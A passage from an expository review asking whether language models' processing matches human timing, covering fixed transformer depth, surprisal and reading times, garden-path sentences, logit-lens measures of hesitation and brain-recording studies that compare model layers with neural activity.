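Even if the assumption is true, it may matter little for lists of realistic length. A network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 moves, so 96 layers might well be enough.

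A person watching the cups would instead follow the moves one at a time, in about 1,024 steps. A forward pass through 96 layers can perform only a few hundred operations in sequence, so it can't follow the same steps, whether or not TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. It might still find the coin by another procedure. The fixed number of layers is therefore a much stronger argument against a process match in one pass than against an output match.

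Written reasoning removes this limit. If the model writes down the new order of the cups after every move, each pass can build on the result of the previous one. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore go through up to 96,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a slightly idealised transformer can track such permutations if the number of tokens it writes can grow in proportion to the input length. If that number can grow polynomially with input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

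So the fixed-depth argument holds for a model that must answer immediately, but not for one that can first reason in writing. Even a model that reasons in writing differs from a person, who can follow the cups silently. The output of its last layer can affect the next pass only through the token that the software chooses. A standard model would therefore have to fit the equivalent of a person's silent hesitation between two cups into one pass, or write some of it down.

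### Cognition as continuous coupling

In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the dynamicists' case that thinking doesn't consist of discrete steps. His main example was the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. A program could do the same job by measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the steam valve, moving it, and starting again.

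Watt's governor does none of this. The engine turns a vertical spindle that has two hinged arms with a heavy ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The angle of the arms, θ, follows the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the angle at which they settle rises from about 38° to 57°. The speed affects the angle at every moment and, through the valve, the angle affects the speed.

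Van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis is that cognition is more like a Watt governor than a computer program, with the brain, the body and their surroundings continuously influencing each other. Hesitation is easy to describe this way. When a person is asked for the capital of Australia, their inclinations to say "Sydney" and "Canberra" would rise and fall continuously until one of them won.

The usual reply is that a computer can approximate continuous change with small steps. A program could update the angle and the speed every millisecond, and use shorter steps if the errors were too large. A simulation of a chaotic system would still drift from the exact path over a long period, but its typical behaviour could remain correct, as with the logistic map. Many modern engines have electronic governors that measure and adjust the speed many times a second, much like the program that van Gelder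 contrasted with Watt's device. The continuity of human thought therefore doesn't show that a computer can't approximate it.

An electronic governor can control an engine only because it keeps measuring the engine's speed and responds to each measurement before the speed has changed much. The same program on a disconnected computer would control nothing, and an ordinary text model is more like that computer. It receives nothing new from the other person while it writes a reply, so it can't rephrase a sentence midway if the listener frowns. It also doesn't change while it waits for an answer. Unless the software adds the time to the input, the input is the same whether the person answers after ten seconds or ten days.

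Shortening the steps wouldn't solve this problem, because tokens have no fixed duration and a transcript can leave out the pauses between them. Some newer systems are closer to the governor. Real-time speech models process sound in short slices as they talk, and models that play games receive new input after each move.

The dynamical hypothesis is therefore a good argument that a model exchanging only finished messages doesn't match the timing of human thought. It doesn't rule out a match in a transformer whose input and training data follow a real clock. The reply about small steps doesn't show that existing language models match human timing either, because training on text may never produce a program that approximates a person's dynamics.

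## Word-by-word reading times and next-word prediction

Reading is a good first test of the claim because a person and a language model can take in the same words in the same order, and researchers can measure how long the person spends on each word. The best-known linking hypothesis for reading relates this time to the word's surprisal.

### Timing a reader

In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word of a text, and the previous word turns back into dashes. The time between two key presses counts as the reading time of the word on the screen. In eye tracking, the person reads normally while a device records where their eyes rest. Gaze duration is the time the eyes spend on a word before they first leave it, and total reading time also includes any later returns. These measures often agree, because readers rarely look at a word twice. About 89% of words in a corpus of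 people reading a novel got only one fixation on the first pass, according to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026).

A hard word can also slow the reader down on the next word or two. Researchers call this spillover, and they usually include the previous word's surprisal in their analyses to account for it.

### From bits to milliseconds

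Surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, holds that the extra time a word takes is proportional to its surprisal:

reading time = a + b × surprisal.

Here a is the time the word would take regardless of its surprisal, which depends on things like the word's length, and b is the added time per bit of surprisal, in milliseconds. In the theory, a reader gives a probability to each possible interpretation of the sentence so far and updates these probabilities at every word. The size of the update, measured as a KL divergence, equals the word's surprisal.

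Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, estimated b from eye tracking. In every language they tested, from Finnish to Korean, each bit added between 2 and 4 milliseconds to the gaze duration. An earlier estimate for English was 3.75 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, surprisal adds 3.75 milliseconds for a word with a probability of 1/2 (1 bit) and 37.5 milliseconds for one with a probability of 1/1024 (10 bits). The difference of about 34 milliseconds is modest compared with the average gaze duration of a little under 250 milliseconds.

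*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 2.2 million reading times from six English datasets. The results favoured surprisal theory over the view that prediction helps only because readers prepare for likely words in advance. Surprisal theory predicts that a word with a probability of 1/10,000 takes about 12 milliseconds longer to read than one with a probability of 1/1,000. On the preparation view, the difference should hardly matter, since nobody would prepare for either word. On the one dataset where people had also guessed each next word, surprisal from the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times at least as well as the human guesses did, possibly because a few dozen guesses can't distinguish an unlikely word from a very unlikely one.

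So a network trained only on text can partly predict how long people look at words. Shain and colleagues don't claim that surprisal is the only cause of reading difficulty, and its effect on any single reading time is small compared with the variation from other causes.

### Better prediction, worse fit

To compare models, researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as word length. They then add a model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell found that the improvement grew steadily as models got better at predicting the next word, a result the argument from prediction would lead one to expect.

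Transformers reversed the trend. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In every family, the fit to human reading times got worse as the models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. Shain and colleagues likewise found that GPT-2 small fitted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

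The amount of training matters as well as model size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then diverged from human expectations. The early and later studies may therefore have examined models on opposite sides of this peak. A child hearing 11 million words a year, which Wilcox and colleagues give as an upper limit, would need about 180 years to hear two billion words. But developers trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on as many as 15 trillion words.

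*Surprisal is Not a Theory* points out that the original release of the Natural Stories Corpus, one of Oh and Schuler's two datasets, misaligned the reading times with the text by one word. The reversal doesn't depend on this dataset, because it also appears in eye-tracking data. But the error is still awkward for surprisal theory, because surprisal had seemed to predict these times well when researchers were matching them to the wrong words. Spillover might explain part of that success.

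### Why larger models fit worse

A language model learns to predict the word that the writer chose, whereas a reading time depends on what the reader expected. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". The writer knew that the next word was "Tupelo", and a large model assigns it a high probability. Many readers don't know where Presley was born, so they slow down at that word.

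Oh and Schuler's analysis of the errors fits this explanation. Larger models increasingly underestimated the reading times of nouns and adjectives, and also underestimated those of names. Oh and Linzen add that a transformer has a nearly perfect memory for earlier text in its input. When a passage appears twice, a model can give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People read the passage faster the second time, but much less so than if they remembered every word.

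This is a serious problem for the claim about scaled models. As a model gets better at predicting the words people write, it also gets better at predicting how long people take to read them, but only up to a point. After that, the model becomes better than people at predicting words and less like human readers.

Training on the test texts, many of which are available online, can exaggerate inverse scaling but isn't needed to produce it. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two large training datasets for the texts of five reading studies. Apart from some short passages in one study, they found no complete passage in both datasets. They then trained three new models on data that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with the test texts, and the larger models still fitted reading times worse in all five studies.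 The effect became stronger when they deliberately trained the models on the test texts.

Michaelov and Levy suggest that the eyes respond mainly to simple statistics. An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it follows the previous few words in a large collection of text. A bigram model uses only one previous word, and a trigram model uses two. Word frequency and bigrams correlated better with reading times than longer n-grams did. Over the course of training, transformers usually fit reading times best when their surprisal most resembled that of bigrams or trigrams. In the Pythia family of models, this resemblance peaked at around two billion training tokens, where Oh had found the best fit.

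They also give a reason based on timing. Planning an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds, so a reader who spends 250 milliseconds on a word must start planning to leave it within about 140 milliseconds. But the N400, a brain response linked to activating a word's meaning, occurs about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes may therefore have to move on before the reader has fully understood the previous words, although readers get a partial preview of a word before looking directly at it.

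If this is right, reading times reflect only a shallow part of comprehension, and a large model might still be a good guide to the rest. Michaelov and Levy note that more powerful models are better at predicting some other measures of language processing. But their evidence is correlational, and many things about a model change during training.

### Chinese readers and brain scans

The n-gram explanation has not accounted well for results in Chinese. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text and compared the models' surprisal with eye-tracking data from three sources. Surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in all three, whereas two earlier studies had found no reliable effect in Chinese. But the effect was weak. In the news reports, the correlation between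 surprisal and total reading time was at most 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

Whether larger models did better depended on the text. The table shows how much surprisal from models late in training improved the prediction of total reading time, measured as a gain in log-likelihood. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because larger datasets produce larger gains.

| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
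|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model moved away from trigram statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports. But on the novel, its fit to total reading time fell only 3% from its peak, compared with 24% on the news reports. Moving away from n-gram statistics therefore can't fully explain why a model's fit gets worse.

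Zhu and colleagues consider genre as a possible cause, but they had only one novel, so they couldn't separate its genre from its other features. Genre alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because one of the five English datasets in the leakage study came from people reading an Agatha Christie detective novel, and larger models fitted that dataset worse. Inverse scaling is therefore common but not universal.

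The same pattern appears in brain scans. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) tested the same 17 models that Oh and Schuler had used. It compared them with two datasets from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as parts of the brain become more active. One dataset came from 78 people listening to stories, and the other from small groups reading short passages. In both, surprisal from larger models predicted activity in the brain's language areas less well. The evidence from the second dataset is weaker, because the decline was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged the data across people. The scans of the story listeners were two seconds apart, which is too slow to time individual words.

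Other studies have found that larger models predict brain activity better, but those studies used the models' internal vectors instead of surprisal. These results needn't conflict, because a vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers about the text so far, while surprisal is a single number about one word. A larger model might represent a sentence's content more as the brain does and still assign higher probabilities to the words that follow than a person would.

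### Garden-path sentences

The clearest failure involves garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong interpretation. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The main verb is actually "fell", and "raced past the barn" means "that someone raced past the barn".

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues with 2,000 participants. Some read sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", and others read a version that began "The girl who was fed the lamb". Over "was" and the next two words, people took more than 300 milliseconds longer in the ambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the model rates a word, was also higher for these words in that version, but only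 by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences from the same experiment, each bit added about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so GPT-2's surprisal predicted a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

At 2 milliseconds per bit, surprisal would have to rise by 150 bits to produce a delay of 300 milliseconds. The three words together would have to be about 10⁴⁵ (2¹⁵⁰) times less likely in the ambiguous version. Changing the slope doesn't help. A slope of 75 milliseconds per bit would turn GPT-2's 4 bits into 300 milliseconds, but an ordinary word with a probability of 1/1024 would then add 750 milliseconds. The model gets the relative sizes of the delays wrong, so it fails on process match as well as timing match.

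Perhaps the model is less surprised because it keeps more interpretations open than a person can. A word's overall probability is an average over the possible parses, or grammatical structures, of the sentence so far:

P(next word) = Σₛ P(next word | s) P(s),

where P(s) is the probability of parse s. Suppose that the correct parse of "The horse raced past the barn" has a probability of 1%, and that "fell" has a probability of 10% under that parse and 0.001% under the wrong one. A reader who keeps both parses gives "fell" a probability of about 0.1%, or 10 bits. A reader who has dropped the correct parse gives it 0.001%, or nearly 17 bits.

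Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with networks that predict the grammatical structure of a sentence along with its words. This let them limit the number of parses the networks kept, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping between two and ten usually produced the largest garden-path effects, as the hypothesis predicts. The effects were smallest with only one parse, apparently because the networks then parsed both versions of the sentence badly. No setting produced a delay close to the human one. Even when the researchers removed every correct parse by hand, the predicted delay was far too small. On ordinary sentences, the networks fitted human reading times better when they kept more parses, so no single limit worked best for both kinds of sentence.

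The missing process seems to be reanalysis, in which readers notice that their interpretation has failed and go back to repair it. An earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and others supports this. Surprisal could account for the delay on trials where people kept reading forwards, but it greatly underestimated how often they went back to reread.

A GPT-type model has no equivalent step within a forward pass. Its vector for "raced" can't change when "fell" arrives. The model can work out the correct interpretation at "fell" or later, but surprisal doesn't measure that work. A model that reread the sentence in a written reasoning trace might take extra steps where people do. Testing this would require counting those steps as well as measuring surprisal.

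### Making models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen think researchers should build models with more humanlike limits, for example by training them on less text. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, teams train models on 100 million words or fewer, about as many as an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. These models can learn a good deal of grammar, but nobody yet knows whether such training fixes the problem with reading times. Researchers could also remove facts from a model that most readers don't know, or reward it for assigning probability to other plausible cities as well as "Tupelo".

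Another approach is to weaken the model's memory for the current text. Several studies have improved the fit to reading times by making models pay more attention to recent words or by hiding earlier ones. However, a 2025 study by Thamma and Heilbron found that a more human-like, fleeting memory helped a model learn language but made it worse at predicting reading times. Most of the evidence that memory causes the mismatch also comes from ordinary texts that weren't designed to test it. Oh and Linzen propose asking readers which facts they know and then timing them on sentences about those facts.

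These remedies may produce better models of reading, but using them means accepting that scale alone doesn't. If researchers adjust a model until it fits reading times, the fit is no longer evidence that human dynamics emerge from predicting text. The adjusted model would need to pass a test that wasn't used in the adjustment, and garden-path sentences would be a good one. The experiment with parses suggests that limiting memory in that way won't be enough.

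*Surprisal is Not a Theory* objects to searching for the model whose surprisal best fits reading times. Surprisal is a measure, and different models can compute similar values in different ways. The paper compared GPT-2 with a Pythia model of similar size on sentences that people had completed. The two models' final probabilities for these completions correlated at 0.92. Inside Pythia, the probabilities of the completions rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply just before the output. At most one of these processes can match the human one, so a good fit between surprisal and reading times can't show that a model processes sentences the way people do.

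The objection is right about surprisal as a number, but surprisal theory also includes a falsifiable claim, that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time wherever it occurs. Garden-path sentences are strong evidence against this claim, at least for surprisal computed from current models. Experiments that change one known feature of a model, such as how many parses it keeps, also partly answer the objection. If the fit improves, researchers know what differs between the two versions, which they don't know when they pick the best of 17 ready-made models.

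## Response times and hesitation compared with a model's layers

Surprisal normally comes from a model's last layer, so it can't show whether earlier layers favoured a different word. If the order of the layers corresponds to the order of steps in human thought, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital might favour "Sydney" in its middle layers, as a hesitant person might at first. The model should also take the most layers to reach its final answer on the questions that make people hesitate most.

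### Reading an answer from each layer

A model normally converts only its final vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same conversion after every layer:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)).

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model uses at the end to score each token. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. This prediction is often a sensible word because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector's format tends to change gradually.

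The earliest predictions are usually crude. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave several models unfinished passages from Wikipedia and used a refined version of the lens. After the first layer of one model, Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third after the last layer. Almost 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe them as statistical guesses, which the model refines as it takes in more of the context.

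### Change of mind and time to decision

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to look for hesitation in 20 models. Eighteen were language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, which had not gone through later training as chatbots, and two were image-recognition models. The tasks covered six domains:

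- recalling a capital city
- choosing the capital from two cities
- classifying animals
- completing a sentence with "man" or "woman"
- judging whether an argument is logically valid
- recognising objects in distorted pictures

In the five text domains, some items had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is far larger, and a whale is a mammal that looks like a fish. Other items, such as the capital of France, had no strong competing answer.

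For each layer, Hu and colleagues calculated how far the correct answer was ahead:

Δₗ = log pₗ(correct) − log pₗ(tempting).

Time to decision is the first layer from which Δ stays at or above zero until the end. If the tempting answer is still ahead at the end, it is the number of the last layer. Change of mind measures how much of the tempting answer's largest lead disappears by the last layer. If m is the lowest value of Δ in any layer and L is the last layer,

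change of mind = 0 if m ≥ 0, and min(0, Δ_L) − m if m < 0.

Suppose a model with six layers has to complete "The capital of Illinois is". The probabilities here are invented:

| Layer | Springfield | Chicago | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.61 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |

Chicago's largest lead is at layer 3, where it is five times as probable as Springfield. Springfield is ahead at the last layer, so min(0, Δ_L) is 0 and the change of mind is 0 − (−1.61) = 1.61. The time to decision is 5.

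If Δ had instead stayed at −0.69 from layer 4 onwards, the model would have answered "Chicago". The time to decision would be 6, and the change of mind would still be −0.69 + 1.61 = 0.92. A positive score can therefore mean either that the model switched answers or only that the wrong answer's lead shrank.

### Where the conflict appeared

Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, as Hu and colleagues expected. Change of mind did not follow this pattern in two domains that required some reasoning. One was judging arguments, where the tempting answer depends on whether the conclusion sounds true. The other was the "man" or "woman" task, where the model might read that a carpenter is somebody's grandmother and then complete "The carpenter is a".

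Word frequency might explain both the conflict and the exceptions. "Chicago" is more common than "Springfield", and "fish" than "mammal", so early guesses based on frequency would favour the tempting answer. In the carpenter task, the tempting word is "man" for some jobs and "woman" for others, so a general preference for the more common word wouldn't consistently favour the tempting one. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation on capital cities, but it fits their results. They also found that the leading option on multiple-choice questions kept switching from layer to layer, so some changes in the leading answer may be routine.

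The resemblance to people still has some value under this explanation, because a famous city may come to a person's mind first for a similar reason. But the model's change of answer would be a simpler process than a person's doubt, in which they consider an answer and reject it.

### Keystrokes, mouse paths and response times

Hu and colleagues then compared the models with human behaviour. In the recall task, 56 people typed the capitals of 42 countries and US states while software logged every keystroke. The researchers measured accuracy, response time, how long people waited before starting their final answer, how many extra keys they pressed and how often they used backspace. In another task, the researchers timed 41 people as they chose between two cities.

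The data on animals came from an earlier study in which 108 people moved a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two categories in the top corners. A path that bends towards "fish" before ending at "mammal" suggests that the wrong answer attracted the person on the way. The researchers measured how far each path bent, how often it changed direction and when the mouse accelerated most.

Hu and colleagues first predicted each human measure from the model's last layer alone, using the model's overall uncertainty, the probability and rank of the correct answer, and that answer's lead over the tempting one. They then added one layer-based measure at a time to see whether it improved the prediction. For each, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how strongly the data support the regressions with and without that measure.

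Many of the layer-based measures, including change of mind and time to decision, improved the prediction when added to the baseline. They also helped when the baseline came from the middle layer, and in the image task. But the results varied widely, and many of the measures explained almost none of the human variation when used alone. The text domains had about 4,000 combinations of 14 layer-based measures, 18 language models and 16 human measures. Some of these would probably look useful by chance, so the broad pattern is better evidence than any single result.

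For capital cities, the researchers tested people only on items with a tempting wrong answer. Differences between the models' layers helped predict which of these items people found harder. Because people weren't tested on items without a tempting wrong answer, this part of the study can't show that they hesitated more over Illinois than over France.

### What happened as models grew

On capital-city questions with a tempting wrong answer, the smallest model, GPT-2, consistently favoured the wrong answer. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the wrong answer in its middle layers and the correct one later. Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, consistently favoured the correct answer. Change of mind was highest in mid-sized language models, even on items without a tempting answer. The difference in time to decision between tempting and ordinary items also shrank as models grew.

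This is evidence that scale alone does not make a model more human-like. The human-like switch appeared in models large enough to find the right answer but small enough for the wrong one to still compete, and it disappeared in larger models. Llama-3.1 405B may answer these questions at least as well as people do, but it doesn't show the hesitation the researchers were looking for.

But a geography teacher might not hesitate over Illinois either, and GPT-2 resembles someone who believes that Chicago is the capital. A fairer test would compare each model with people at a similar level of knowledge, or give larger models harder questions. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a forward pass is more like one person's thinking or an average over many people.

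Model size also had no consistent effect on how well the layers predicted human behaviour. Larger models better predicted people's accuracy and response times when people chose between two cities or judged arguments, but they did worse on the animal task. The benefit of size levelled off when people recalled capitals.

### Early layers and fast readers

Reading studies also allow depth to be compared with time, because some measures of reading capture an earlier stage of processing than others. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, calculated surprisal from every layer of models with up to 66 billion parameters. Surprisal from early layers usually fitted gaze durations and self-paced reading times best. Surprisal from later layers usually best fitted two slower measures, the N400 brain response and response times in the Maze task,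 where people choose which of two words continues a sentence and so have to understand each word before moving on.

One set of stories had data from both self-paced reading and the Maze task. Surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the prediction of self-paced reading times by 23.6 thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. For the Maze task, the improvement was 1.6 for the first fifth and 31.8 for the last.

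These results also show that inverse scaling, the poorer fit of larger models, came from using only their last layers. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted human data as well as smaller ones or better. Having more layers to choose from gives larger models some advantage, but typically around 80% of their layers beat the best last-layer result from the same family, so the improvement didn't depend on finding one lucky layer. Larger models still did worse on Maze times for the stories, and on gaze durations in several languages other than English.

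However, the layers that fit fast reading best contain an unfinished prediction. Their surprisal resembles that of a bigram model, which is consistent with Michaelov and Levy's suggestion that the eyes respond mainly to simple statistics. Later layers make the prediction more accurate but less like a reader's. A large model's earlier layers can therefore predict eye movements well even when its output doesn't resemble a reader's predictions.

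The match between early layers and fast measures might also reflect how much context each uses, which wouldn't require layer depth to correspond to time. Kuribayashi and colleagues point out that early layers use less context and that the Maze task demands more context than ordinary reading. In a follow-up study, *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) found the reverse pattern in passages with difficult grammar, so no fixed layer corresponds to a given moment in reading.

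### The depth at which a word resolves

Riccio and Maturo's own study, from November 2026, tested whether depth matters for individual words. Two words can have the same final surprisal even though the model settled on one prediction early and the other late. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position of the changes in a word's surprisal, weighted by the size of each change:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|.

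Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, s₀ is its surprisal before the first layer, and vᵢ is the midpoint of layer i on a scale from 0 to 1. If a word's surprisal in a four-layer model falls by 5 bits at the first layer and 1 bit at each of the others, its resolution depth is about 0.31. If the 5-bit fall comes at the last layer instead, the resolution depth is about 0.69, although the final surprisal is the same.

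Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on about 82,000 words from eight English datasets. People took longer to read words that resolved in later layers, and the words after them, than equally surprising words that resolved in earlier layers. The effect was small. Resolution depth improved predictions of reading times about one-fiftieth as much as final surprisal did. For GPT-2 on a dataset of newspaper articles, a typical increase in resolution depth increased reading time by about 1% for that word and slightly more for the next one.

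The gain disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks didn't produce it. But the gain varied a lot between datasets. The average gain per dataset was close to zero, apparently because the extra terms made predictions worse in some of the smallest datasets. For both GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the overall gain came mostly from a single dataset.

They give two possible explanations. Words that need more computation might take people longer to read, which would support using depth as time. Alternatively, the probability that guides a human reader might lie between those of the different layers, so that combining layers gives a better estimate of it. An average of surprisal over all the layers, which ignores their order, also predicted reading times. Adding resolution depth to this average improved the predictions only slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically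 significant. This makes the second explanation at least as plausible as the first.

### Whether depth can stand for time

All of these results depend on reading the inner layers correctly. The logit lens assumes that an inner vector is already in the format the output needs, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a critical limitation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some models. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer that brings that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

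Hu and colleagues got similar results with both lenses, but the choice of lens sometimes matters. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the best fit for one set of N400 data was in the first fifth of the layers with the logit lens and in the last fifth with the tuned lens.

Even an accurate reading may not show what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers can rely on information that doesn't appear among the top-ranked tokens. Changing the vectors is a stronger test. Gupta and colleagues took a vector from a model judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they inserted the vector in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later ones. The switch came at about the depth the tuned lens had predicted,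 so the lens can track a real stage in the computation. The experiment didn't test a switch from a tempting answer to a correct one.

Another problem is that the model has a fixed number of layers, so it takes as long to compute "Springfield" as "Paris", even if it settles on "Springfield" at a later layer. Time to decision therefore measures the layer at which the prediction settles, not how long the model takes to answer.

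Models might still use more of their layers on harder questions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models short family stories and asking how two people were related, which required combining two to ten relationships. In some larger models, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier when there were fewer relationships to combine. Most smaller models showed little difference. The evidence was clearer after training on the task, so learning to predict text doesn't seem to generally lead models to use more layers for harder problems.

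As with shared mistakes, the human times and the layer measures could agree only because the same items are hard for both people and models. Controlling for the last layer's probabilities removes only part of this shared difficulty. Hu and colleagues conclude that similar properties of an item may help or hinder both. Riccio and Maturo propose an experiment that varies how much computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability fixed. If people slowed down on the items that needed more computation, that would be much stronger evidence that a model's depth can stand for human processing time.

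## The timing of brain activity compared with a model's layers

A response time measures only the total time between a question and its answer. Brain recordings show some of what happens in between, so researchers can check whether successive layers of a model correspond to successive moments of brain activity. fMRI is too slow for this, but electrocorticography (ECoG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) can follow changes within a fraction of a second. ECoG uses electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain, and MEG measures the brain's weak magnetic fields from outside the head.

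### Predicting a brain signal from one layer

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a recorded brain signal from a language model's internal vectors. A person listens to a story while researchers record their brain activity, and the language model processes a transcript of the same story. For each word, the researchers take the model's vector after one particular layer. They then choose an electrode and a delay, such as 200 milliseconds after the word begins, and fit the equation

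ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Here ŷ is the predicted signal at that electrode and delay, and x₁ to xₖ are the numbers in the word's vector. The regression sets the constant b and the weights w₁ to wₖ so that the predictions come as close as possible to the recording. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual signals for words that weren't used to fit the regression.

Repeating this for many delays gives a curve for each layer, which peaks at the delay where that layer best predicts the signal. If layer 10 peaks at 150 milliseconds and layer 40 at 300, the deeper layer matches later activity.

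A high score means that some weighted sum of the layer's numbers tracks the signal. It doesn't show that the brain computes the same numbers or reaches them by the same steps, because the regression can use any part of the vector that helps predict the signal.

### Deeper layers and later activity

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used ECoG recordings from nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven of them had electrodes in the four language-related regions the researchers chose. The language model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each electrode, the researchers ran a separate regression for every layer at every delay, from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it in steps of 25 milliseconds,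 which made 7,728 regressions.

In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area, deeper layers matched later activity. The correlation between a layer's number and its peak delay was 0.85 for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had correctly predicted, and the pattern also appeared for words it had failed to predict. The correlation was 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. The middle superior temporal gyrus, close to the early auditory cortex, showed no clear order. This exception is unsurprising, because a model that never receives sound would be unlikely to reflect the stages of hearing. Llama 2, a newer model, gave similar results.

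Goldstein and colleagues also tested features from traditional linguistics. They described each word by its speech sounds, its meaningful parts (such as "un-" and "-ing"), its grammatical role and its meaning, and treated these four descriptions as successive layers. The descriptions predicted brain activity less well than GPT-2 XL did, and the times at which their predictions peaked followed no reliable order. This result favours language models over only one version of the traditional account. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of turning linguistic theory into numbers might do better, and they released the recordings so that others could try.

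A simpler explanation for the order is that early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers mostly represent the current one, and the layers between them contain a mixture. To test this, the researchers created 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers by blending GPT-2 XL's first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers followed the brain's timing significantly better than the artificial ones. The researchers also checked whether early and late layers predicted the signal only because they resembled layer 22, the best predictor overall, and found that these layers carried useful information of their own.

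### When the order appears

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested 22 models on MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They reversed the regression, predicting a model's vectors from the brain signal. They took nine layers from each model and calculated a temporal score, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time when its match with the brain peaked.

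The average peak times of nine of the models gave a temporal score of 0.99. GPT-2 XL scored lowest of the nine, at 0.85. The order also appeared in Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. The order therefore does not require attention over the whole text, which a brain could hardly perform.

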